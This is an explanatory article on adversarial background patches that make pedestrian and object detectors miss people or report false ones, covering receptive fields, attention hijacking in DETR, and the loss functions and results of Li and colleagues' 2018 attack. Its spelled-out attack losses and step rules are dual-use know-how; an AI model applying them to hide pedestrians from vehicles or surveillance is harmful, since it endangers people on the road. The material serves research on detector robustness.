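# Background patch attacks on pedestrian and object detectors

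## Object detectors and attacks from the background

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that reports which objects are in an image and where. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance cameras use detectors to find pedestrians. A background patch is a small region of the image, away from any pedestrian or other object of interest, whose pixels an attacker has tuned with the detector's own gradients to cause mistakes. The patch can make the detector miss people in plain view or report people who are not there, depending on the attacker's aim.

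Researchers have more often studied the on-person patch, a pattern that a person wears or holds to avoid detection. An on-person patch changes the pixels that the detector has to recognise. A background patch leaves those pixels unchanged, so its success depends on how strongly pixels in one part of an image affect the detector's output for another part.

### What a detector outputs

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangular box and a score for each class it can recognize, such as person or car. Many detectors also output an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a detector that later became a common target for attacks. It predicts 85 numbers for every candidate box: four for position and size, one for objectness, and 80 scores for the classes in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.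 The network makes these predictions on three grids, from coarse to fine, with three boxes per grid cell. This produces thousands of candidates per image, most of which cover background and should score close to zero.

YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector, meaning that it produces all its boxes and scores in a single pass over the image. The design comes from *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), whose network divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. It scored a box for a class by multiplying the box's confidence (objectness, adjusted for how well the box fits) by the probability of the class given that an object is present. A box with confidence 0.9 and a person probability of 0.9 thus scores 0.81 as a person. If an attacker lowers either factor to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09, and a system that reports only boxes scoring above, say,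 0.5 will no longer report that person.

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each proposal. In the standard example, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides over a grid of image features and scores nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each position. An image of 1000 × 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. Removing overlapping boxes leaves about 2,000 proposals, and the second stage classifies the best of them, for instance the top 300. A pedestrian whose region has too low an objectness score never reaches the classifier. One-stage detectors are faster and used to be somewhat less accurate, though according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) the gap has narrowed considerably.

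Both designs tend to produce several boxes for the same object, and removing the duplicates requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is shifted 50 pixels to the side, they share 10,000 pixels and cover 30,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.33.

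Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU to delete duplicate boxes. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) describes the usual greedy version, which accepts the highest-scoring box, rejects every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The rule assumes that strongly overlapping boxes belong to one object, which is often false in a crowd. *NMS by Representative Region* (2020) reports that NMS with a threshold of 0.5 removed nearly 10% of pedestrians in crowded scenes even when it was given their true boxes, as though a perfect detector had found everyone. NMS therefore causes some missed pedestrians even without an attack.

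Newer detectors have changed parts of this design. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, but their own model by default outputs at most 300 final detections without it. An optional second output branch keeps the older scheme of dense predictions followed by NMS. For each of 8,400 candidate positions, this branch outputs four box values and the class scores, but no separate objectness score. A patch attack that lowers objectness in YOLOv3 therefore has to target the class scores in YOLO26 instead.

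### Precision, recall and mean average precision

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with hand-labelled ones and count a detection as correct if the IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

In a street scene with four pedestrians, a detector that finds three and raises one false alarm has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.75. If an attack adds five more false alarms, precision falls to 3/9, or 0.33, while recall stays at 0.75 because the detector still finds the same three people. If the attack instead hides two of the three, recall falls to 0.25.

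Both figures depend on the confidence threshold at which the system starts to report a box. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence. The evaluator sorts all detections of one class by score, gradually lowers the threshold, and plots precision against recall at each step. AP is the area under this curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Many papers give mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Others average mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards boxes that fit tightly. Usage varies, so readers have to check each paper's definition before comparing results across papers.

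Because AP depends only on the order of the scores, the same false alarms can lower it a lot or not at all. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten detections, one of them false. AP is 0.81 if the false detection has the highest score and 0.9 if it has the lowest, the same as it would be without the false detection. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) states the general rule that a false positive does not affect AP if it scores below the lowest-scoring correct detection. The figures for the four pedestrians are below, with the usual smoothing of the curve, which gives each recall level the best precision reached at that level or any higher one.

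| Detector output | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three found, one false alarm with the lowest score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three found, six false alarms, all scoring below the real people | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three found, six false alarms, all scoring above the real people | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Many papers report only the change in mAP, which can fall because the attack hides pedestrians, because it creates confident false ones, or both. An attack can also add false alarms without changing mAP. Those false alarms still matter in use, because a car or an alarm system reacts to every box above its fixed threshold, regardless of how that box ranks in a test set.

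### Pixel gradients and white-box access

A digital image is a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, with one for each colour of each pixel. The gradient of a detector's score with respect to the pixels is a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the score changes as that pixel value rises and everything else stays fixed. An attacker uses this gradient to adjust the pixels so that the detector makes more errors, while leaving the network's parameters fixed. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the parameters so that the network makes fewer errors on a fixed set of images.

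Many tiny changes to background pixels can combine into a large change in a detector's score. In an invented example, a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.80, and a typical pixel value in a patch of pavement has a gradient of 0.00001 per step, up or down. Changing that value by 10 steps out of 255 moves the score by only 0.0001. But a patch of 50 × 50 pixels in three colours has 7,500 such values. If the attacker moves each one by 10 steps in whichever direction lowers the score, the changes add up to 0.75, and the score drops to 0.05.

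The straight-line estimate holds only for small changes, so in practice the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. With x for the original image, p for the patch contents and m for a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

and each step replaces p with p − η · ∂L/∂p, where η is the step size and L is a loss, a single number that is low when the attack succeeds. The mask keeps every pixel outside the patch as it was. To hide a pedestrian, L can be the objectness score of the candidate boxes around that person. To create one, L can be the negative of the score at some empty spot, so that lowering L raises the score.

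The number of steps makes a large difference to an attack's strength. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) allowed each method they tested only 10 steps. Under that limit, DPatch, a visible-patch method whose original code ran for up to 200,000 steps, lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector only from 58.1 to 54.4. They chose the limit because repeated queries might expose an attacker, but this matters less for someone who can compute the patch on a private copy of the detector.

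Computing these gradients directly requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters or can reconstruct them. Anyone has this access to a detector with published weights. If the model is secret, the attacker can query it and observe its outputs, or compute the patch on a substitute detector and hope that it also works on the target. White-box tests therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do, but are weak evidence of how the same patch would affect an unknown system.

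### Suppression and creation

A suppression attack (also called a hiding, vanishing or false-negative attack) makes the detector miss real objects. A creation attack (also called an appearing or fabrication attack) makes it report objects that are not there. Nguyen and colleagues call these two goals object vanishing and object fabrication, and also list miscategorisation (the box stays but gets the wrong label), random output (any wrong result will do) and inference latency (invented boxes overload the NMS step and slow the detector down).

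Missed pedestrians are the obvious danger, and *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defences, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that fails to see one. False detections can do harm too. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there endangers its passengers and the traffic behind it, and guards who get a stream of false alarms may stop checking them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, give the example of fire-suppression systems, where a false detection sets off the extinguishers. They also found that good detectors make such errors without any attacker. When they added 3,772 ordinary photographs containing none of the COCO classes to the usual test set, the AP of a strong detector, YOLOv9-E, fell from 72.8 to 65.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They chose photographs that another detector had already got wrong, so the drop overstates the everyday rate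 of false alarms. Even so, a test of creation attacks needs a count of the false detections that occur without the patch.

### Placement and visibility

Nguyen and colleagues also sort attacks by region: on the object, on the background, or unrestricted, where any pixel may change. Of the 23 methods in their table, 16 are unrestricted, six act on the object, and one, a 2018 method by Li and colleagues, acts on the background. The survey lists the goal of Li's method as random output, although the text describes the method as a way to increase false positives. Some definitions of patch attacks exclude background patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), for example, describes the attacks as placing an optimised patch on an object.

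Papers on defences make finer distinctions. *DetectorGuard* and *ObjectSeeker* (2022) both distinguish patches over the victim object, close to it and far away from it, and *DetectorGuard* cites earlier attacks that succeeded from far away. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground around the car. The ground patches count as background patches even though they lie right beside the car, so the distance between a background patch and its target can vary greatly between experiments.

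Attacks also differ in how much they may change each pixel. A faint perturbation keeps every pixel value close to the original, with a typical limit of 10 steps out of 255, so a person notices little or nothing. It suits an attacker who can alter the image file, because a printer and camera would lose most of the faint signal. A visible patch replaces the pixels with any pattern the attacker likes, and the attacker can print it. A background patch can be of either type, since Li and colleagues used faint changes confined to background regions.

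*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) made the visible patch widely known. They trained a round sticker across many images, positions, sizes and angles, a technique called expectation over transformation. When they placed the printed sticker on a table next to a banana, an image classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Brown and colleagues reasoned that the sticker determined the label because it was more salient than anything else in view. Because a detector labels separate places in an image, whereas a classifier gives one label for the whole image, they expected a detector to identify the sticker as a toaster and the sticker "not to affect other portions of the image". If that were right, a background patch could create a false object at its own location but could not hide a pedestrian elsewhere. The expectation fails if the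 pedestrian box's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, extends as far as the patch.

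## Why pixels outside a person affect detection

A patch on a wall can hide a pedestrian several metres away only if the network carries information from the patch's pixels to the pedestrian's box. Convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring positions, layer by layer, so a distant patch's influence reaches the box in many small steps. Transformer detectors have layers that connect every position in the image directly to every other. On digital images, researchers have used distant patches to hide objects from both kinds of network. In each case, the effect almost disappeared when they blocked the route from patch to object inside the network.

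### The receptive field of a convolutional network

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer below, typically 3 × 3 positions. Each first-layer output therefore depends on 3 × 3 pixels. Each second-layer output depends on 3 × 3 first-layer outputs, whose windows together cover 5 × 5 pixels, and every further layer widens this region, called the receptive field, by two pixels. Most networks also shrink the grid, for instance by computing an output only at every second position, and the receptive field then grows much faster. After five halvings, neighbouring grid cells are 32 pixels apart, so one more 3 × 3 layer widens the receptive field by 64 pixels.

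The theoretical receptive field is the whole image region that can influence an output. Pixels outside it have no effect on that output. This limit rarely protects fast detectors such as YOLO, because the receptive fields of their final layer cover the whole image, as *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) points out.

Pixels within the receptive field differ greatly in how much they influence the output. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence by the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, the same quantity that a patch attack uses. Pixels near the centre have larger derivatives because more routes through the network connect them to the output. In a one-dimensional network of ten layers, with windows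 two positions wide and all weights equal to one, the output depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel reaches the output by 252 routes and each end pixel by one, so the derivative is 252 times larger in the middle than at either end.

As layers accumulate, these counts approach a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. For n layers with windows k positions wide, the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, while the standard deviation of the curve is

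√(n(k² − 1) / 12).

Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. It grows with the square root of the number of layers, so its share of the theoretical field shrinks as layers are added. With 20 layers of width 3, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but two standard deviations on either side of the centre cover only about 15. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels wide, and the same span covers only about 29.

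The derivation assumes a simplified network, but trained networks show the same pattern. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards, when it covered roughly 7% of the theoretical field's area.

A small derivative makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. A Gaussian curve falls to about 1/90 of its peak three standard deviations from the centre. By the straight-line estimate from the previous section, a patch there would need about 90 times as much total pixel change as one at the centre to move the score equally far. Ordinary scenery is unlikely to produce such a coordinated change, but an attacker can by tuning thousands of pixel values together. The derivatives also depend on the input, so they can grow as the patch changes.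 The patch's effect should still weaken with distance, as Li and colleagues observed with faint background changes.

### Hiding objects from the corner of the image

Saha and colleagues tested whether a patch can exploit this distant influence. They used YOLOv2, the predecessor of YOLOv3, and photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 labeled object classes. They placed a patch of 100 × 100 pixels near the top-left corner of each 416 × 416 image, covering just under 6% of its area. For each class, they kept only the images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch, which left 1,286 of 2,097 images for the person class.

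The attack computed a separate patch for every image, starting from black and taking up to 250 gradient steps. Its loss pushed the detector toward wrong class scores at the grid cells containing objects of one chosen class, and left the objectness score alone. Before scoring, the evaluation removed false detections that overlapped the patch, because confident ones would lower AP even if the patch had no influence at a distance. Any remaining drop in AP has to come from changes elsewhere in the image.

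| Patch in the corner | mAP over 20 classes | Person AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.04 | 75.62 |
| White, 100 × 100 | 76.33 | 75.69 |
| Random noise, 100 × 100 | 76.20 | 75.60 |
| Tuned, 50 × 50 | 73.77 | 74.54 |
| Tuned, 75 × 75 | 66.79 | 70.35 |
| Tuned, 100 × 100 | 55.42 | 59.87 |

The white and random patches cover the same part of the scene as the largest tuned patch but do not reduce the detector's accuracy. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from the tuned pattern rather than from covering the corner. It also depends heavily on size, since a patch with a quarter of the area lowered person AP by only about one point.

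AP fell by about 35 points for trains and aeroplanes, about 16 for people and 5 for dining tables. These drops may understate how many objects a detector would miss in use, because Saha and colleagues counted every box with a score above 0.005. A system with a higher threshold could miss people who were counted as detected in this test.

The patch could also lower objectness, the other factor in YOLO's score. When Saha and colleagues tuned it to do this instead, with up to 2,000 steps per image, mAP fell to 58.49. They also tried to make the detector give existing objects a chosen wrong label. Measured against these false labels, mAP rose from 0 to 18.61, so relabelling worked on some objects but was harder than hiding them.

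To test conditions closer to driving, they used KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. They trained one universal patch per class, again for the top-left corner, where people and cars seldom appear. Person AP fell from 51.7 to 34.2 and car AP from 59.0 to 31.8. The detector was trained on PASCAL VOC, not street scenes, which may help explain the modest scores without an attack.

### Blocking the route with 1 × 1 filters

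If the patch works because information spreads between positions, a network without that spread should resist it. Saha and colleagues built such a network by changing every filter after the sixteenth layer of YOLOv2 to 1 × 1, so that each filter combines features from only one position. The later layers matter most because they work on the coarsest grid, where a 3 × 3 filter covers the largest area of the image.

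Universal patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24 on the normal network. On the 1 × 1 network, mAP was 59.55 without a patch and 59.57 with one, and person AP fell only from 66.01 to 65.85.

This is good evidence that the corner patch needs the later layers to carry its effect to the objects. It is weaker evidence for the explanation Saha and colleagues prefer, that the patch exploits contextual reasoning. A detector reasons from context if it has learned, for example, that a road makes a car more likely. But wide filters carry every kind of signal across the image, including strong activations that have nothing to do with learned relations between scenes and objects, and 1 × 1 filters block all of them. The comparison also assumes that the patches were made for the network under test, since a patch tuned for a different network might fail for that reason alone. Saha and colleagues did attack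 each model separately when they compared YOLOv2 with their main defence.

The 1 × 1 network is not a practical remedy, because it loses 17 points of mAP on clean images. Some of that loss probably comes from the narrow receptive field cutting off parts of large objects, not just from losing background context. Sofas (from 76.96 to 43.04) and trains (from 87.59 to 54.52) had some of the largest losses, whereas bottles and cars lost about six points each. Saha and colleagues give the same explanation and looked for defences that limit the field according to the size of each object.

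### Attention as a direct link between distant positions

Transformer detectors can combine information from distant parts of an image without relying on layer-by-layer spread. The first, DETR (Detection Transformer, 2020), uses a convolutional network to turn the image into a grid of feature vectors, called tokens. An encoder then combines information across the tokens, and a decoder predicts boxes and classes from the result. DETR has no objectness score and no NMS step.

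The exchange works through dot-product attention. From each token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The similarity between the query of token i and the key of token j determines how much token i takes from token j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The new content of token i is the average of all the values, with the weights aᵢⱼ. The distance between the two tokens does not appear in the formula, although the network adds position information to the tokens and can learn to favour near ones.

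The exponential lets one token dominate. Suppose an image has 625 tokens and token i's query is equally similar to all the keys, so each key gets a weight of 0.16%. If a patch raises the scaled similarity of one key by 10, that key gets 97% of the weight. Token i then contains almost nothing about its own part of the image.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed that a patch can do this to nearly all queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away, so moving one key toward the query cluster makes it more similar to every query. An ordinary patch attack makes little use of this. In the models Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so the attack changes what the patch's token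 contributes much more than how much weight it gets. They added a loss that directly raises the similarity between all queries and the patch's key, before the exponential step.

The test used 100 COCO images and four versions of DETR. The patch measured 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, and lay near the top-left corner. The attack pushed all predictions toward the background class, which makes the detector miss objects. The test excluded boxes that were more than half covered by the patch. This is a little less strict than the test by Saha and colleagues, because the patch could still touch part of a large object.

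| DETR version | mAP, clean | Ordinary patch | Patch with attention loss | Attention-loss patch, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 48.85 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

The last column comes from a control in which Lovisotto and colleagues left the patch in the image but replaced the single token at its centre with the same token from the clean image. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and nearly all of it in one version. The control isolates the cause better than the 1 × 1 filters do, because the detector stays the same and only one of several hundred or several thousand tokens changes. The replacement helped little against ordinary patches (R50 rose from 34.91 to 38.96), so those patches must act through several tokens.

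Tests on image classifiers suggest that patch position affects transformers less than convolutional networks. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch covering 0.5% of the image in the corner and then in the centre. ResNet50, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 49.0% with the corner patch and 31.1% with the central one. The accuracy of ViT-B, a transformer, was close to zero in both cases. Distance still matters in transformers, however. In *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined attention maps from a transformer detector. They found that attention weights fell with distance from the query, and that a patch built to draw attention disturbed nearby regions most. They placed their own patches on the objects.

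### Newer transformer detectors

Many later detectors use deformable attention, in which each query takes information from only a few sampled points, for example four, instead of from every token. The network computes the positions of these points from the query. A single token therefore can't capture all the queries, because most of them never sample it.

Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, confirmed that the earlier kind of attention patch did little to Deformable DETR, even at larger sizes. They then attacked the sampling points. In their most elaborate version, a source patch shifts the points of other queries onto a second patch, which contains the pattern that causes the errors. With patches covering less than 0.4% of the image, AP on 40 test images fell to 0. They spread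 the patches over the image without keeping them off objects, so the result shows that sparse attention can be attacked, but not how well a patch confined to the background would work.

The second target, a system that combines seven camera views of the same pedestrians, gives better evidence of influence at a distance. Its queries sample points from all the views, and patches in only some of the views lowered the accuracy of the whole system. A patch in one image can thus disturb features in another.

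Attention remains vulnerable to whole-image attacks in larger and more recent models. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) changed every pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 to scramble the attention weights at the objects. The mAP of DETR fell from 42.1 to 0.97. On DINO, a detector with deformable attention, it fell from 56.8 to 1.44, while random noise of the same strength left it at 56.2. An earlier study of standard attacks, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), also concluded that attention gives no extra protection. It found that attacks computed on one DETR variant often worked on others but seldom on Faster R-CNN. However, both studies altered the objects' own pixels, so neither measures the effect of changing only the background.

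Patch tests on transformer detectors are still rare in some fields. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a 2026 review of 107 papers, found 26 that used a specific detector architecture. Of these, 21 used YOLO models and four used transformer-type detectors.

### Creating objects in the background

A background patch has to hide a pedestrian from outside the pedestrian's box, but it can create a false pedestrian from inside the false box, at the centre of the receptive field, where pixel changes affect the detector's output most. The amount of change needed to create one then depends on how close the detector already is to reporting an object in the empty background.

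Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, put a definition to this. They call a false object a phantom, and define the background boundary margin as the smallest change to a background region that turns it into one:

B = min ‖x′ − x‖ₚ, subject to C(x′) = C₀

Here x is the original image, x′ is the image with its background altered, C is the confidence of a candidate box, and C₀ is the threshold between background and object. The double bars denote the size of the change, for instance the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The object boundary margin is the smallest change that produces a phantom on top of a real object. Wang and colleagues state that the background margin is, on average, no larger than the object margin.

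Their evidence for this comes from experiments on latency attacks, which overload NMS with phantoms. When they followed one attack step by step, phantoms appeared in the background first and on real objects only later. Across several datasets, the background also ended up with more phantoms than real objects did, and each phantom there required fewer altered pixels. The difference was especially large in BDD, a dataset of driving scenes in which vehicles and pedestrians are small.

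The number of phantoms is weak evidence by itself, because background fills most of a typical street image and offers more room for them. The order of appearance and the smaller change per phantom are stronger evidence. Even so, the attacks altered the whole image, including the objects, although the definition confines the change to the background. Part of the score for a phantom on an empty stretch of road may therefore come from pixels elsewhere. A patch would have to achieve the same result with far fewer pixels, though it could change each of them much more.

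The comparison also does not show whether creating a false pedestrian detection is easier than hiding a real pedestrian, because the object margin concerns an extra false box on a real object, while a suppression attack has to remove a true box.

Wang and colleagues attribute the small background margin to non-robust features there, which are patterns that help the detector on normal images but change their meaning under tiny alterations. They therefore concentrated adversarial training on the background. They also found that the surrounding scene affects which phantoms are easy to create. When they tried to create cars and boats in four images, a race track yielded more cars, a beach more boats, the sky slightly more boats, and a plain black image about equal numbers of both. They expect phantom people to be easier to create on a road for the same reason, but this small test did not include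 people.

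## Faint patches fitted to a single image

*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2018) introduced a background attack that hides real objects and creates false ones at the same time. The attack uses white-box access to the detector to make faint changes to a few rectangles of background in a single image. Earlier attacks had mostly tried to make detectors miss objects, but Li and colleagues argued that false detections matter just as much in practice. Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) presented a revised version at the British Machine Vision Conference.

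The "single shot module" in the title is the part of a detector that produces candidate boxes in one pass. This is the whole network in a one-stage detector and the first, region-proposing stage in Faster R-CNN.

### Three losses

Each candidate box j has a score sⱼ(c) for every class c, including background, and its scores sum to 1. The first stage of Faster R-CNN has only two classes, background and object.

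The true positive class loss (TPC) attacks the labels of correct detections:

TPC = −Σⱼ zⱼ log sⱼ(ĉ)

The switch zⱼ is 1 if box j currently detects a real object, meaning that its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5 and its score for the right class exceeds 0.1. Otherwise zⱼ is 0. The symbol ĉ stands for the wrong class with the highest score. The loss falls as that score rises, and because the scores sum to 1, raising it lowers the score for the right class.

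Suppose a pedestrian's box scores person 0.80, background 0.15 and bicycle 0.05. Then ĉ is background, and the attack suppresses the detection. If the background and bicycle scores were swapped, the attack would start by changing the label from person to bicycle. In the first stage of Faster R-CNN, background is the only wrong class, so the loss always favours suppressing the detection.

The true positive shape loss (TPS) attacks the boxes. A detector starts from a reference box and predicts four corrections, Δx and Δy for the centre and Δw and Δh for the width and height:

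TPS = exp(−Σⱼ zⱼ [(Δxⱼ − Δx̄ⱼ)² + (Δyⱼ − Δȳⱼ)² + (Δwⱼ − Δw̄ⱼ)² + (Δhⱼ − Δh̄ⱼ)²])

The symbols with bars are the corrections that would give the true box. The loss is 1 when every prediction is perfect and approaches 0 as the errors grow, so lowering it pushes the predicted boxes off their objects.

A displaced box is less dangerous than a missing one. If a box covers only the top 40% of a pedestrian, its IoU with the true box is 0.4, and the usual scoring counts one missed person and one false detection. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, point out that a car would still brake for such a box. They therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box at all. They studied on-person patches, but the objection applies equally to a loss designed to displace boxes. In one example from Li and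 colleagues, a bear keeps its correct label while its box shifts.

The false positive class loss (FPC) creates objects:

FPC = −Σⱼ rⱼ log sⱼ(c′)

The switch rⱼ is 1 if box j overlaps no real object and has an IoU above 0.1 with one of the patches. The class c′ is the highest-scoring class in that box, excluding background. The IoU condition requires false objects to overlap a patch and also limits their size. A box that fully contains a patch qualifies only if its area is less than ten times the patch's, so a patch of 50 × 50 pixels can produce a false person of just under 100 × 250 pixels.

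The full attack minimises the unweighted sum of the three losses. The attacker needs no hand-labelled boxes, because the detector's own output on the unaltered image can serve as the ground truth. The formulas assume that background is a class, so they need changes to work with detectors that have a separate objectness score, such as the original YOLOv3.

### One gradient step on the false positive loss

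A candidate box on empty pavement might have scores of 0.90 for background, 0.06 for person and 0.04 for everything else. Person is the leading object class, so it becomes c′, and the loss is −log 0.06 = 2.81.

The network computes the scores from raw numbers called logits, one per class, written uₖ:

s(k) = exp(uₖ) / Σₘ exp(uₘ)

With this formula, the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the score of that class, except for class c′, where it is the score minus 1. A step of size 2 subtracts twice the gradient from each logit.

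| Class | Score before | Gradient | Change in logit | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90 | +0.90 | −1.80 | 0.26 |
| Person | 0.06 | −0.94 | +1.88 | 0.68 |
| Other | 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

The last column is each old score multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, with the results rescaled to sum to 1. For person, 0.06 × e^1.88 is 0.393. The three products sum to 0.579, so the new person score is 0.393 / 0.579, or 0.68. A system that reports boxes scoring above 0.5 would now report a pedestrian on the empty pavement.

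The real attack can move only pixels, never logits. The gradient for a pixel value p adds up its effects through all the logits:

∂L/∂p = Σₖ (∂L/∂uₖ)(∂uₖ/∂p)

Changing one pixel value shifts a logit very little, so the attack has to change thousands of them together to raise the person logit by 1.88. The same pixels also affect the predictions for neighbouring boxes and the boxes around real objects, so a change that helps the attack in one place can hurt it in another.

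### Choosing, growing and stopping

The attack computes the gradient of the combined loss for every pixel in the image, then groups nearby objects and selects three patches for each group. A candidate patch starts at 0.2 of the object's size, with one of five aspect ratios from 0.67 to 1.5. The algorithm slides candidates across the background and picks those with the largest total gradient strength, where pixel changes affect the loss most. Patches may not overlap, and they must stay at least 0.2 of the longest box side away from the objects, or 40 pixels for a pedestrian 200 pixels high.

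In every later round, each patch grows by a strip about 10 pixels wide in a 640 × 480 image. It grows up, down, left or right, whichever adds the most gradient strength, and never shrinks. The growth rule does not include the minimum distance, so a patch may end up closer to a pedestrian than it began. However, Li and colleagues describe all the changes as lying outside the objects' boxes.

The pixel step is

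x ← clip(x − λ · (m · g) / ‖m · g‖₂)

where x is the image, g the gradient and m the patch mask. Clipping keeps every value between 0 and 255. Dividing by the length of the masked gradient gives each step the same total size, λ = 30, however strong or weak the gradient is. Three colour patches of 50 × 50 pixels hold 22,500 values, so one step changes them by a root-mean-square average of 30 / √22,500 = 0.2.

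The attack stops after 250 rounds, or earlier if the detector no longer finds any real object. It also stops when the image becomes too distorted. The measure of distortion is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

where e is the root-mean-square pixel change inside the patches. A higher value means a fainter change. Li and colleagues set the lower limit at 35 decibels for two-stage detectors and 30 for one-stage ones, because lossy image compression typically gives values between 30 and 50. These limits correspond to average changes of about 4.5 and 8.1 steps out of 255. If a step goes past the limit, the algorithm returns the image from the round before.

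In the three-patch example, if the patches did not grow, about 23 steps in the same direction would reach the stricter distortion limit and about 40 would reach the looser one. The distortion limit may therefore end many runs long before round 250. The rule about real objects suits a suppression attack better than a creation attack, because it ends the run even when further steps could strengthen the false detections.

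### Results on 13 detectors

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 random images from the COCO 2014 validation set. They used 13 detectors, all now superseded: eight one-stage detectors and five versions of Faster R-CNN with different base networks (the part that extracts features from the image). As a control, they filled the same patches with random noise of equal strength. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for nine of the 13 detectors.

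| Detector and base network | No change | Random noise | TPC | TPS | FPC | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet50 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet101 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet152 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |
| SSD, ResNet50 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 33.9 | 27.9 |
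| SSD, VGG16 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| FSSD, VGG16 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 38.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 33.5 |

Random noise never lowered a detector's mAP by more than 1.8 points. The three losses together reduced mAP by about 42% on average, in both one-stage and two-stage detectors, and gave the lowest score on 11 of the 13 detectors. FPC alone did slightly better on YOLOv3, as did TPS alone on FSSD with VGG16.

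The clearest evidence of suppression is the effect of TPC on Faster R-CNN, where the loss only raises the background score of proposals around real objects. It lowered the mAP of the ResNet101 version from 66.0 to 39.9. The pixel changes were all outside the objects and averaged no more than 4.5 steps out of 255. It is less clear that the effect of TPS is dangerous. TPS cut the mAP of SSD with VGG16 by 36% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but by 51% at 0.7, as one would expect if it pushed many boxes only partly off their objects.

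FPC lowered mAP more than TPC did on all eight one-stage detectors, but on none of the five versions of Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN's second stage probably explains the difference, since it can reject a false proposal but cannot recover an object that the first stage never proposed.

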